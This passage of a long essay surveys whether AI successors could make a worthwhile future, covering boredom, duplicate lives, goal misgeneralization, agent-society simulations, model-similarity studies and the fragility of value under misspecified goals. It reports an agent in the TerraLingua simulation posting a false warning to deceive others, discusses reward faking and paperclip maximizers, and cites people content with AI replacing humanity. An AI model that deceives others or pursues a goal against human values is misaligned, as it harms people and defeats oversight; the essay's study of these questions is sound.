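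Kashdan also objects to concluding that what some people value would be good for everyone. A monk who has spent decades in one room and is nearly always content may have lived as well as someone who keeps changing jobs and continents. And if new perspectives were good however much they hurt, starvation or a war zone could improve a life. Psychologically rich lives do seem to contain some pain. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026) found that thrill, compassion and grief characterized such lives in a study of 435 people.

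These surveys are about individual lives, and a future can be varied even if no one in it wants much variety. If everyone in a population got the kind of life they preferred, with 60% choosing a happy life, 28% a meaningful one and 12% a rich one, their world would contain people living very different lives, such as monks, nurses and explorers. So the small share who prefer a rich life doesn't show that people would accept a world where everyone lived the same life.

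### People who like repetition

The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt in a comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, asking whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or only his own. Hanson observed that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year as long as the money, status and sex keep coming. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

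Another commenter contrasted people who can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who need each new Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. Giving the first group ever more complex entertainment would waste resources. The second group might consume far more than the first, so the commenter wondered whether it would be fair to give each group half of the resources. The Mario Kart players could then go on for much longer.

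Hanson is probably right that Yudkowsky overestimates how much people want to learn, and the preference for stable, happy lives is consistent with this. But Hanson's winners still have some variety in their lives. A salesman who has used the same pitch for 20 years still meets new customers, and every race in Mario Kart goes a little differently. Another reply to Hanson made this point, adding that such people would find life unbearable if it became even remotely as repetitive as a video game. Their contentment is evidence that people need less novelty than Yudkowsky thinks, but not that they need none.

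### Whether interesting things run out

People who do want novelty might find it harder to get in a very long future. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left to live for in a "solved world", where machines do every practical task better than people can. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. A civilization with full control over its own brains could abolish boredom, and its members might be permanently fascinated by watching paint dry, but their lives might still be boring.

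Some interesting things can happen only once. No one else can be the first to discover natural selection, and if the deepest truths about nature are few, a civilization may find most of them early and be left with details. Bostrom sees a similar decline within a single life. An infant discovers that objects persist and that other people exist, and hardly anything an adult learns is as momentous. Yet adults don't usually think the best of life ended in infancy, so people may need such discoveries less than they suppose.

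How fast the supply of new interest shrinks also matters. Suppose the first century of an endless life contains one unit of new interest. If each later century contains half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2. If instead the second century contains a half, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the total grows without limit, though it is only about 7.5 after a thousand centuries and 14.4 after a million. Such a life would never run out of new interest, but almost all of its centuries would be very dull compared with the first.

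People might delay the decline by enlarging their minds, since a larger mind can take in things that a human brain can't. They could also let themselves forget. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that eating strawberries every six months may never match the first time, but the pleasure doesn't obviously keep falling. Whether a rediscovery is as good as a discovery is much the same question as whether Chisholm's forgetful viewer should prefer the music.

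Understanding might also use up novelty. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each brings new positions. Then it learns to watch its own code and sees the same routine repeatedly sorting moves and extending the best one. He calls this a nightmare, not a prediction, and suggests that a mind could choose not to count its basic workings as repetition. A reader added that intelligence would still discover new things even if its method stayed the same. Musicians who can analyze a Bach partita don't seem to enjoy it less.

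Besides interest, Bostrom's case for utopia rests on pleasure, the texture of experience, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they give themselves (as in games), and ties to other people and to traditions. A future with no great discoveries left to make could still have all of these and be very good.

### A second copy of a happy life

Leibniz's example of a thousand copies of Virgil is easy to dismiss because books have no experiences. Suppose instead that two computers each run the same happy person's whole life, with exactly the same thoughts. We have to decide whether this counts as one life or two before we can ask how much the second run adds.

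In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one between them, and the universe is large enough that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere, then preventing an experience of torture here would achieve nothing, because the same experience would exist anyway. Bostrom finds this implication hard to accept.

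A second identical life might be worth less than the first. On the additive view, n identical lives worth w each are worth n × w in total, because happiness matters to whoever has it, and it matters no less when someone far away is enjoying the same thing. The opposing view discounts copies. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the total is w for one life, 1.5w for two and 1.75w for three, and even a trillion copies are worth less than two different lives worth w each.

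A discount for duplicates, like any objective with diminishing returns, needs a way to measure how different two lives are. *Complexity based moral values* suggests a gradual measure, in which the value of several lives grows like the length of a single description of them all. If two lives take a million bits each to describe and have nothing in common, they take two million together. If they are identical, they take only slightly more than one million, because the second needs just an instruction to copy the first. Two people who were identical until a few minutes ago would take very close to the lower figure. The post claims that this roughly matches how people feel about duplicates.

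The feeling that duplicate lives add little value is less convincing when the copies are in danger. If identical people were trapped in two burning houses, hardly anyone would think the second rescue almost pointless. Likewise, a second identical torture seems as bad as the first. Discounting duplicates also makes the value of saving someone depend on whether that person has a copy in another galaxy.

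Much of this trouble disappears if the discount applies only to decisions about whom to create. A person who already exists has just as much to lose if copies of them exist, and a copy created to suffer would have its own grounds for complaint. Someone deciding how to populate an empty galaxy could still reasonably prefer a million different happy lives to a million identical ones. The additive view, like any simple sum, gives that preference no weight.

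People won't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, and most think this is sensible. They also won't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one, which Yudkowsky and others call a mistake. In *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity* (2009), Wei Dai asked what justifies treating the two so differently. An obvious answer is that the strangers are different people while the film is the same each time, but this doesn't apply to the disputed case, in which the hundred strangers are identical.

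### Futures that belong to someone else

The additive answer is no longer only a theoretical puzzle, because software is easy to copy. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that could get far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that attacks this line of thought, quotes their view that total well-being would be much greater in a world populated mainly by such minds. The essay also describes a compromise they considered, in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. Out of a billion galaxies, humans would get 100,000. The essay dismisses this as a terrarium, but humanity would have vastly more material resources than it has now.

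Some people would go further and let AI replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor". One researcher at a major AI company was content for humans to die out because AI had learned from human writing, so something of the human spirit would survive. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher cited by AI Frontiers, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. He did not base these estimates on a survey.

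The American public seems much less willing to hand over the future. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a poll by Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies regard as successes:

- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 65% opposed a world without work.
- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 72% opposed legal rights for AI.

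Many people apparently think they would owe sentient AIs something but would rather not bring them into existence. In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, conducted in the US in late 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 48% would include them among the beings whose interests count morally. But 58% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 63% a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), moral concern for AI had risen by 2023.

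The questions behind these figures concern power, work, rights and new technology, and the people answering would have to live through the change. Their answers therefore don't show whether they think a varied world of happy non-humans would be worthwhile. Someone could oppose giving up control to AI and still think it good for a distant galaxy to be full of contented aliens.

An older survey of 183 Americans, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, comes a little closer to the question of value. Seventy-eight percent judged human extinction bad, and people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse (correlation 0.51). This suggests they were thinking partly of what the future would contain, not only of the deaths. Researchers could test this better by describing two futures after a peaceful human extinction, one empty and one full of flourishing successors, and asking how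 much of the loss the successors make up for. They could then vary whether the successors were conscious, how much they differed from each other, and whether they remembered anything about humanity.

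## Simple training signals and the complex goals they leave behind

Whether a civilization of AI successors would be worthwhile depends largely on what its members want, which may have little to do with the objective that shaped them. Natural selection favored leaving offspring, but it produced people who want friends, music and discoveries, many of whom use contraception.

### How selection for offspring gave people other goals

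An animal that wanted nothing except to spread its genes is possible in principle. As Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter*, it would not need to feel hungry, because it would know that starving animals leave no descendants and eat for that reason. It would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its chances of spreading its genes. A woman with the same single goal who was past childbearing would look after her grandchildren until she took more from the family than she gave, and would then kill herself.

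Brains could learn long before they could plan, so evolution didn't produce animals whose only goal was to reproduce. An animal can notice that an apple tastes good, but it can't foresee that the sugar it eats in autumn will turn into fat and keep it alive through the winter to mate in spring. Genes that built brains with a reward for sweetness therefore spread, and each brain only had to learn how to get more apples. Similar rewards evolved for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and finding things out.

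When human ancestors began to plan, they used that ability to get more of these existing rewards. Natural selection couldn't scrap the rewards and make descendants the only goal, as an engineer might have. So people still pursue the old rewards even where they no longer lead to children, as when they have sex with contraception or listen to recordings of Bach.

In AI training, the goal an agent learns can likewise differ from the training signal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, but it does not directly set the reward as the agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward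 during training, so the reward did not favour either behaviour.

### Whether many goals lead to a varied future

Some people are optimistic because selection for something as simple as offspring left humans with many different wants, and training on a simple reward might do the same for an AI. Such an AI would presumably build a varied world, with paperclips at most a small part of it.

The first half of this inference is reasonable, but having many goals doesn't mean having the ones people care about. The same selection for leaving offspring gave foxes a drive to chase rabbits and rabbits a drive to run away. Humans are probably kind in large part because our ancestors lived among relatives and allies, and helping them often helped spread their own genes. An AI that learns by solving mathematics problems has no relatives, so its training may not reward kindness.

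Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training could produce 1,000 different drives, all equally likely, and that people care about 10 of them. An agent that picks up 10 drives would have just under a 10% chance of getting at least one that people care about. Real training doesn't select drives at random, and a drive to explore should turn up often because it would help with so many tasks. Kindness to weaker beings seems much less useful to an agent that doesn't depend on them.

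Having many goals doesn't guarantee much variety either. As Wei Dai's alien shows, a single goal that keeps growing with the available resources can take up nearly all of them, however many other goals the agent has. Even if 20 goals shared the universe equally, it might contain just 20 kinds of object in enormous numbers. People would find this dull because, as *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, they also evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge. An agent without such tastes would have no reason to add more kinds of object.

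The variety of human wants could also be a passing stage. Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection might make an intelligent species care only about descendants. Training may reach that point faster than evolution, because it adjusts a network's connections directly, while evolution works through genes. If so, more training could leave an AI with fewer goals, each closer to the reward. The optimistic inference would then apply mainly to agents whose training stopped early.

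### Minds that start from human text

Today's language models first learn to predict human writing, in a stage called pretraining, rather than to maximize a simple reward. If a model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its error is −log₂ p bits, so the error is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth. Training reduces the average error over a vast collection of text. The formula is short, but calculating the error requires the text, which is full of evidence about what people like, fear and admire.

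Developers reward correct answers or approved behaviour only after a model has learned from human writing. By then it can already discuss friendship and fairness and tell a kind act from a cruel one. The first brains evolved without any such knowledge to build on. The rewards may therefore mostly strengthen or weaken tendencies the model picked up from people, which makes it more likely that some of its eventual goals will be recognisably human.

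Optimists add that different networks trained on data about the same world often represent it in similar ways. This is some evidence against the idea that each new AI will be alien in its own unpredictable way. But the similarity is only partial, as the images that fooled classifiers showed, and it concerns what a network represents, not what it tries to achieve. To predict text well, a model has to predict the words of torturers as well as nurses. An agent can know what kindness is without being kind, and could use that knowledge to manipulate people.

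The balance between the two stages matters too. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it reported using roughly as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. As reinforcement learning's share grows, it becomes less safe to assume that the human starting point determines the result.

### Would such minds be worthwhile successors?

Yudkowsky has proposed, as a test for a good future, that it should contain conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. In one optimistic estimate, a writer on LessWrong splits this test into six properties and guesses how likely AI successors are to have each one.

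| Property | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models already seem aware of themselves, though perhaps without feelings |
| There is more than one of them | 90% | Running many separate copies is practical, and distance would divide even a single mind |
| They care about each other | 99%, if they want fun | Minds that want fun would want company |
| They get bored | 90% | A working agent has to break out of loops |
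| They don't fake their own rewards | 80% | Cheating makes agents useless, so developers have to prevent it early |
| They keep learning | 90% | Successful agents already do |

A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so repeating a phrase makes another repetition more likely, and the model can get stuck. An agent built on such a model needs a mechanism that detects the repetition and pushes it to try something else. Human boredom may serve the same function over longer periods.

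The product of the six figures is 46%. The writer lowers this to about one in three because the list leaves things out, and thinks a successor with a temperament close to humanity's could achieve about 70% of the value of a future that humans built.

The multiplication treats the properties as independent, but they probably aren't. An agent that keeps learning is also likely to have some way of breaking out of loops. Even if each figure is right, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 80%, depending on how the properties are correlated.

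The writer makes a worse mistake in using the same figures to dismiss the paperclip maximizer. Multiplying the chances that each property is absent gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or four in ten million. This is the chance that an AI lacks all six properties, but a paperclip maximizer could have some of them. One critic replied that a self-aware group of coordinating agents that avoided loops, made real paperclips and kept learning would still be a paperclip maximizer.

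This reply seems stronger than the estimate it answers, because most of the reasons in the table show only that a property is useful. An agent needs to notice when it is stuck, but an agent whose goal is paperclips isn't stuck when it makes a billion identical ones. A factory's control system can restart a jammed machine and go on making identical screws. Refusing to fake rewards doesn't help either, because it would keep a paperclip maximizer making real paperclips.

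Consciousness might also disappear later, as in Bostrom's economy of unfeeling programs. The argument about fun is stronger, because wanting fun is at least a goal. But the evidence for it in the table is boredom, honesty about rewards, and learning, and an agent could have all three without enjoying anything. The best reason for hope is still the human text, though the estimate relies on it less than one might expect.

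### A world of agents without an assigned goal

If training on human text gives models human-like wants, those wants might show when the models have no assigned task. *TerraLingua* puts 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent loses one unit of energy per step, regains energy by eating, and dies when it runs out or turns 100 steps old. Agents can move, talk, give or steal energy, and spend energy to create offspring. They can also write texts, called artifacts, that remain after the writer dies. Other agents can read, change, take or destroy these texts.

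The standard prompt tells each agent that it has "no set goal". It may choose its own, and the prompt suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting, among other things. All agents run on the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but each has its own personality scores for traits such as openness and dominance, and its offspring inherit these with small random changes. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

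| Version | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No suggestions about what to do | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Encouragement to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and the longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The agents encouraged to create wrote the most, but they neglected food and hardly reproduced. No agent could live longer than 100 steps, so their populations typically died out soon after the first generation. Any society that follows a single instruction too closely could fail in a similar way, although this prompt had explicitly asked the agents to balance creativity and survival.

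The most common artifacts were short messages, such as greetings and lists of food locations. Agents also used artifacts to divide the grid into zones or propose joint projects. They rarely set up something like an institution, such as a "collaboration wiki" or a portal for sharing energy. Late in one run, agents posted orders for everyone to report to a command hub, then manifestos for freedom in response, then more orders. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south to have the area to itself. Generosity was much more common than aggression, which the researchers attribute to developers training such models to be cooperative.

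Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the novelty of each new artifact from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier ones in the same run. Most scored zero, and in the standard version only about one in 250 scored above 3. The scale also favours early artifacts. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" got a 5 at the start of a run, when there was nothing to compare it with.

The researchers care more about whether agents build on earlier work, so they traced which artifacts had influenced which others. The longest chain averaged 175 links in a standard run and 102 in the version with plentiful food, even though that version had a larger share of highly novel artifacts. When agents couldn't see existing artifacts, the chains stayed short, which is good evidence that shared records help ideas accumulate. But because so many artifacts scored zero, a long chain may consist largely of small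 edits to the same food map.

The experiment is weaker evidence about goals. The world forces every agent to look for food, and the personality scores push agents in different directions. When the researchers removed the suggestions from the prompt, the number of artifacts per agent fell by more than half, so much of the creativity seems to have been a response to the prompt. The agents' ideas of what a society contains, such as wikis and manifestos, clearly came from human writing, and a model can reproduce these without caring about them.

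The experiment doesn't show that such societies must stagnate, either. The model's connections never changed during a run, so agents could learn only through short notes to themselves and the texts around them. The agents also ran on a fairly small model, and their artifacts could only be read. For example, an "energy sharing hub" that was supposed to transfer energy couldn't transfer any. Agents that could build working tools might have had far more to invent.

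### Loops that settle down

In May 2025, Anthropic described what happened when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The copies had little instruction except that they could do as they liked, and they nearly always began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other more and more warmly, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that many different conversations end up in. It had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

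When two copies of Claude talk to each other, each reply becomes the other copy's prompt, so even a slight tendency can grow. If every message were 10% warmer than the one before, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as warm as the opening message. A person in the conversation would probably have changed the subject before then. Because this can happen without either copy having bliss as a goal, the outcome doesn't show that Claude really wants bliss.

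Anthropic also saw the state in about 13% of longer automated tests in which the model had a particular task or role, so it doesn't occur only when the model has nothing else to do. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the model really prefers the state. A better test would be whether the model gives something up to reach it, for example by choosing it over a task the model otherwise tends to pick.

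Loops between image and text models also converge. One model draws a picture from a description, another describes the picture, and the new description becomes the next prompt. *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports on 700 such loops, each run for 100 rounds. The loops started from very different prompts, but the pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock motifs, including stormy lighthouses, cities at night and palatial rooms.

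A description leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the image model tends to fill the gaps with something typical. In an earlier example from *Learning How To Ask* (2024), a loop that began with the words "a happy day" went from a wedding shoot to a generic walk in a garden, although every picture still fitted the words. Loops that started from a picture stayed closer to their starting point, because a picture specifies more details than a short phrase.

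A later study, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), measured how much such loops change from one round to the next. From the second round on, the similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75, where 1 means that the measure finds no difference. The changes thus become small quickly, but this doesn't show that the loops end up in the same place, because small changes in every round could still add up to a large one.

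These loops don't select for better pictures, so lighthouses are not a goal in any useful sense. The experiments show what happens when information is repeatedly lost in a narrow channel and a system with strong expectations fills in the gaps. People do this too. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett found that stories became shorter and more conventional as they were retold from person to person.

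Newer image models can be repetitive even without a loop. In examples from *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 illustrated "marriage" three times with wedding rings and hearts, and "freedom" with open arms or released birds. Other models found different ways to depict the same ideas. Three pictures per word are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that better drawing hasn't eliminated the repetition.

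### The same answers from different models

A world with many AIs might be more varied than a world with one, but only if the AIs differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They asked 25 models to answer each request 50 times. They then converted the answers into lists of numbers and used these to score how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same.

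In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity between models could come from shared training data or from one model training on another's text, but they couldn't check this because companies keep the details secret.

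People also judged the answers, with 25 people rating each example. Automated judges, including the reward models that developers use in training, matched human ratings less closely where people disagreed. A reward model gives an answer one score for everybody. Training on that score may favour an answer that everybody finds acceptable over one that half of the readers love and half dislike. This could narrow what models produce even if each judgement behind the score were fair.

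A re-examination weakens some of these findings. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the best-known test, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the original study, the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the new answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers using more than one metaphor.

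Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such a distribution by its effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If one idea has 85% and 15 others have 1% each, there are 16 ideas, but the effective number is only about 2.3. Among the models' answers that committed to a single metaphor, it was 1.86. The correction therefore makes the models look more uniform in one way, since there is one dominant answer instead of two. But it also shows that they sometimes produce rarer ones. And time turned out to be among the least varied of the 12 topics that the researchers tried.

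Their other main objection is that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if they contain different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition probably remains. But nobody measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, and many people would also compare time to a river.

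Each answer in these tests starts afresh, so there is no feedback, unlike in the conversations between two Claudes. The tests show which answer a model gives most readily, but that doesn't reveal its deepest values any more than a metaphor produced on the spot reveals a person's. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, without any new training. An agent that had rivers as a goal would presumably keep returning to them even when asked for something else.

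## How far a goal can be wrong before the future is empty

An AI that starts from human writing may well end up with goals that partly match what people want. Pessimists think a partial match would not be enough. Their argument for a barren future has four premises:

1. A powerful AI's goal will differ at least slightly from what people want.
2. The AI will optimize hard, so it will reach an outcome close to the best its goal allows.
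3. That outcome will be worth almost nothing to people.
4. Nothing else will be strong enough to limit the AI or correct it.

The argument also assumes that the AI will have goals. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual reasons to expect this before looking for weaknesses in the case. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will pay for them. Training may also produce such systems by accident, and a system that has some goals may become more consistent in pursuing them.

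Few people dispute the first premise, since hardly anyone expects an exact match. Most of the disagreement is about how much a mismatch costs.

### When a small error is costly

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives an extreme case. Putting a minus sign in front of a perfect description of human values changes about one bit, and an AI that optimized the result would produce the worst possible world. But the proposal also points out that small changes usually have small effects. If value varies smoothly around the best outcome, then close to that outcome

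loss ≈ ½ × curvature × shift²

where the shift is the distance between the AI's favourite outcome and people's, and the curvature measures how sharply value falls away from the peak. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and the shift is 0.1. With a curvature of 0.01, people lose 0.00005, which nobody would notice. With a curvature of 100, they lose 0.5, or half of everything. Small losses can also add up. If value depends on 100 separate features, each with a curvature of 1 and a shift of 0.1, each feature costs only 0.005 but together they cost 0.5.

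When values are linear, a tiny change in an AI's goal can turn the best outcome into the worst. Suppose an AI divides a budget between two goods, and people value the first at 10 per unit and the second at nothing. If the AI rates the first correctly but the second at 10.1, it spends the whole budget on the second, and people get nothing they value. If it had rated the second at 9.9, it would have spent the whole budget on the first, as people wanted. The AI is badly wrong about the second good in both cases.

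A wrong goal does less damage when returns diminish. For example, if people and the AI both value the square root of each quantity, the AI spends about half the budget on each good, and people get 70% of the most they could have had.

Errors that are small everywhere also do only limited damage. If the AI's rating of every outcome is within ε of the true value, people can lose at most 2ε, because the AI can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most ε and underrate the one people would choose by at most ε. If the second good were worth 9.9 and the AI rated it at 10.1, people would lose only 1%. An empty future therefore requires a large error about at least one outcome, and an AI that finds that outcome and brings it about.

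It's hard to rule out such errors by testing. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post from the group Dovetail Research, imagines an AI that controls two railway switches where two trains meet:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

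The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, and it makes the trains crash.

The accompanying paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), proves a general version. A goal counts as catastrophic if pursuing it hard enough always drives human value to its minimum, whatever optimization method the AI uses. If people rate no outcome as perfect, a goal can be catastrophic even if it's wrong about only one outcome. If they rate 50 of 1,000 outcomes as perfect, a catastrophic goal has to be wrong about at least 51, because it must underrate all 50 and overrate a terrible one. When outcomes vary continuously, no test that tolerates any errors can exclude every catastrophic goal, because the overrated region around the worst outcome can always be too small for the test to detect.

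These theorems show that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The Dovetail post concedes that the goals in its proofs are unnatural. Assuming that training favours simple goals doesn't help either, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and the choice of language can make the chance of catastrophe as large or small as one likes.

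In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how a slightly wrong goal might agree with the right one in familiar situations but not across the much larger range of possibilities that a powerful AI searches. If so, people could expect the outcome that scores highest on the wrong goal to be only about as valuable as one picked at random. Carlsmith adds that this argument still needs an explanation of when and why the two goals stop agreeing.

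Part of the answer depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose each plan's score is its real value plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. On average, half of any score is then real, so a plan that scores 8 is worth about 4, and searching harder still leads to better plans. The pessimists' argument requires errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. In that case, the plan with the top score is the one with the biggest error, and its real value is about average.

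### Goals that leave something out

Yudkowsky's best-known examples remove one ingredient, such as boredom or consciousness, from an otherwise correct goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses goals of this kind. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but increasing any of them uses up resources. The AI's goal includes only some of these attributes. If the world settles at the AI's optimum, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the AI could reduce a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that its goal includes.

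Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to 100 or less. The best result is 5 of each, a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it maximizes only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to about 19.5 by the time the unused resources run out. The system then takes resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1.

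Their main theorem is that maximizing an incomplete goal eventually makes things as bad as one likes, under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit has to be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

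The first condition tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it requires, than the one before. These diminishing returns make the outcome worse here, because extra revenue does less and less to make up for a collapsing community. They limited the damage in the earlier case, where the AI overrated a worthless good.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the first condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The world starts with 2 of each, and an AI maximizes happiness alone. The world ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, slightly better than the initial total of 4. The condition is too weak because it holds here even though the AI does no harm, since beauty can't fall below zero. It is too strong because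 it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, although an incomplete goal can clearly do harm under such a measure.

Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, the AI will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition seems plausible for a feature like consciousness, and it doesn't require value to have no lower limit.

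But a future can be worse than the present and still be far from empty. In Neth's example, the AI's objective leaves out half of what people care about, and they still get 64% of the best possible total.

A goal that includes everything that matters can still go badly wrong if it trades those things off at the wrong rate. The Dovetail post describes an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients only by serving fewer meals. For every combination where improving one means giving up some of the other, there is a goal that always rewards more of both and ranks that combination highest. One such goal leads to as many meals as possible and no satisfied customers.

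### Whether values add or multiply

The loss from leaving a value out of an AI's goal depends on how the values combine. Suppose friendship is worth at most 100 units, which one galaxy can provide, and another good is worth 1 unit per galaxy. An AI whose goal omits friendship controls a billion galaxies and produces only the other good. People lose about a ten-millionth of the total value if the two values are added, but all of it if they are multiplied.

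In the first case in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, only a few human values keep growing with resources. Wei Dai was optimistic about this case, because a superintelligence with just those values could give people nearly all they want. Programmers might even be able to write these values down by hand, without extracting the rest from human brains. Dai presented this as a possibility worth investigating, because people don't know which of their values would keep growing.

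Even if the value of a future is the sum of its separate goods, an AI's goal must include the goods that keep adding value as they get more resources. An AI that valued friendship but not such a good would waste nearly all the possible value by this measure, though the people in the one galaxy it devoted to friendship might be content.

Yudkowsky's claim that losing a single ingredient can destroy everything fits much better with multiplying the values of the ingredients than with adding them. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, since many people think that friendship and beauty are worth nothing if nobody experiences them. It is less plausible for boredom. A future in which conscious people lived the same wonderful day over and over could still be enormously valuable if the value of duplicate lives adds up. Human values probably combine in both ways, so leaving out some of them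 would make the future worthless, while leaving out others would only make it less valuable.

### Faces without noses

Katja Grace raised a different objection in 2019. In Yudkowsky's examples, someone writes down human values and forgets an item, which Grace compared to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A program that learns to draw faces from photographs doesn't make that mistake, and its faces are much better than anything a person could specify by hand. A system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples might similarly be slightly off without leaving out anything as basic as consciousness. Grace also doubted that written descriptions had to be so bad, since the bad ones came from writers who had spent perhaps an hour on the problem rather than from a hundred people working on it for a century.

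Critics replied that producing a typical face, which requires a good model of ordinary faces, is a different task from finding the image that a face detector scores highest. The highest-scoring image may look nothing like a face, as with the images that fooled classifiers. An AI that searches for the future with the highest score is doing the same kind of search.

Defenders of Grace's analogy answered that nobody has to use a learned model that way. Image generators get good results by combining a score with a strong preference for realistic images, and an AI could choose plans similarly. The critics replied that a preference for the typical does little harm with faces, because faces are common in the training data. But they argued that a really good future would probably look strange to people today, so an AI that stayed close to familiar plans might never reach it.

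Grace has the stronger case in this exchange on what machines can learn, and the critics on what happens under a hard search. The exchange does not settle the second premise, that someone will run such a search.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people who disagreed about whether value is fragile had been picturing different kinds of AI. Fragility is how much the outcome changes when the goal changes, so it depends on how the AI turns its goal into action. People who call value fragile imagine a superintelligent maximizer, and those who disagree imagine many modest systems under human supervision, so they may both be right. Turner also separated the original thesis from predictions about AI. The thesis is that something that shares human values has to steer the future, because most uses of the universe's resources do nothing for people. This doesn't show that it has to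 be a maximizer with a perfect goal.

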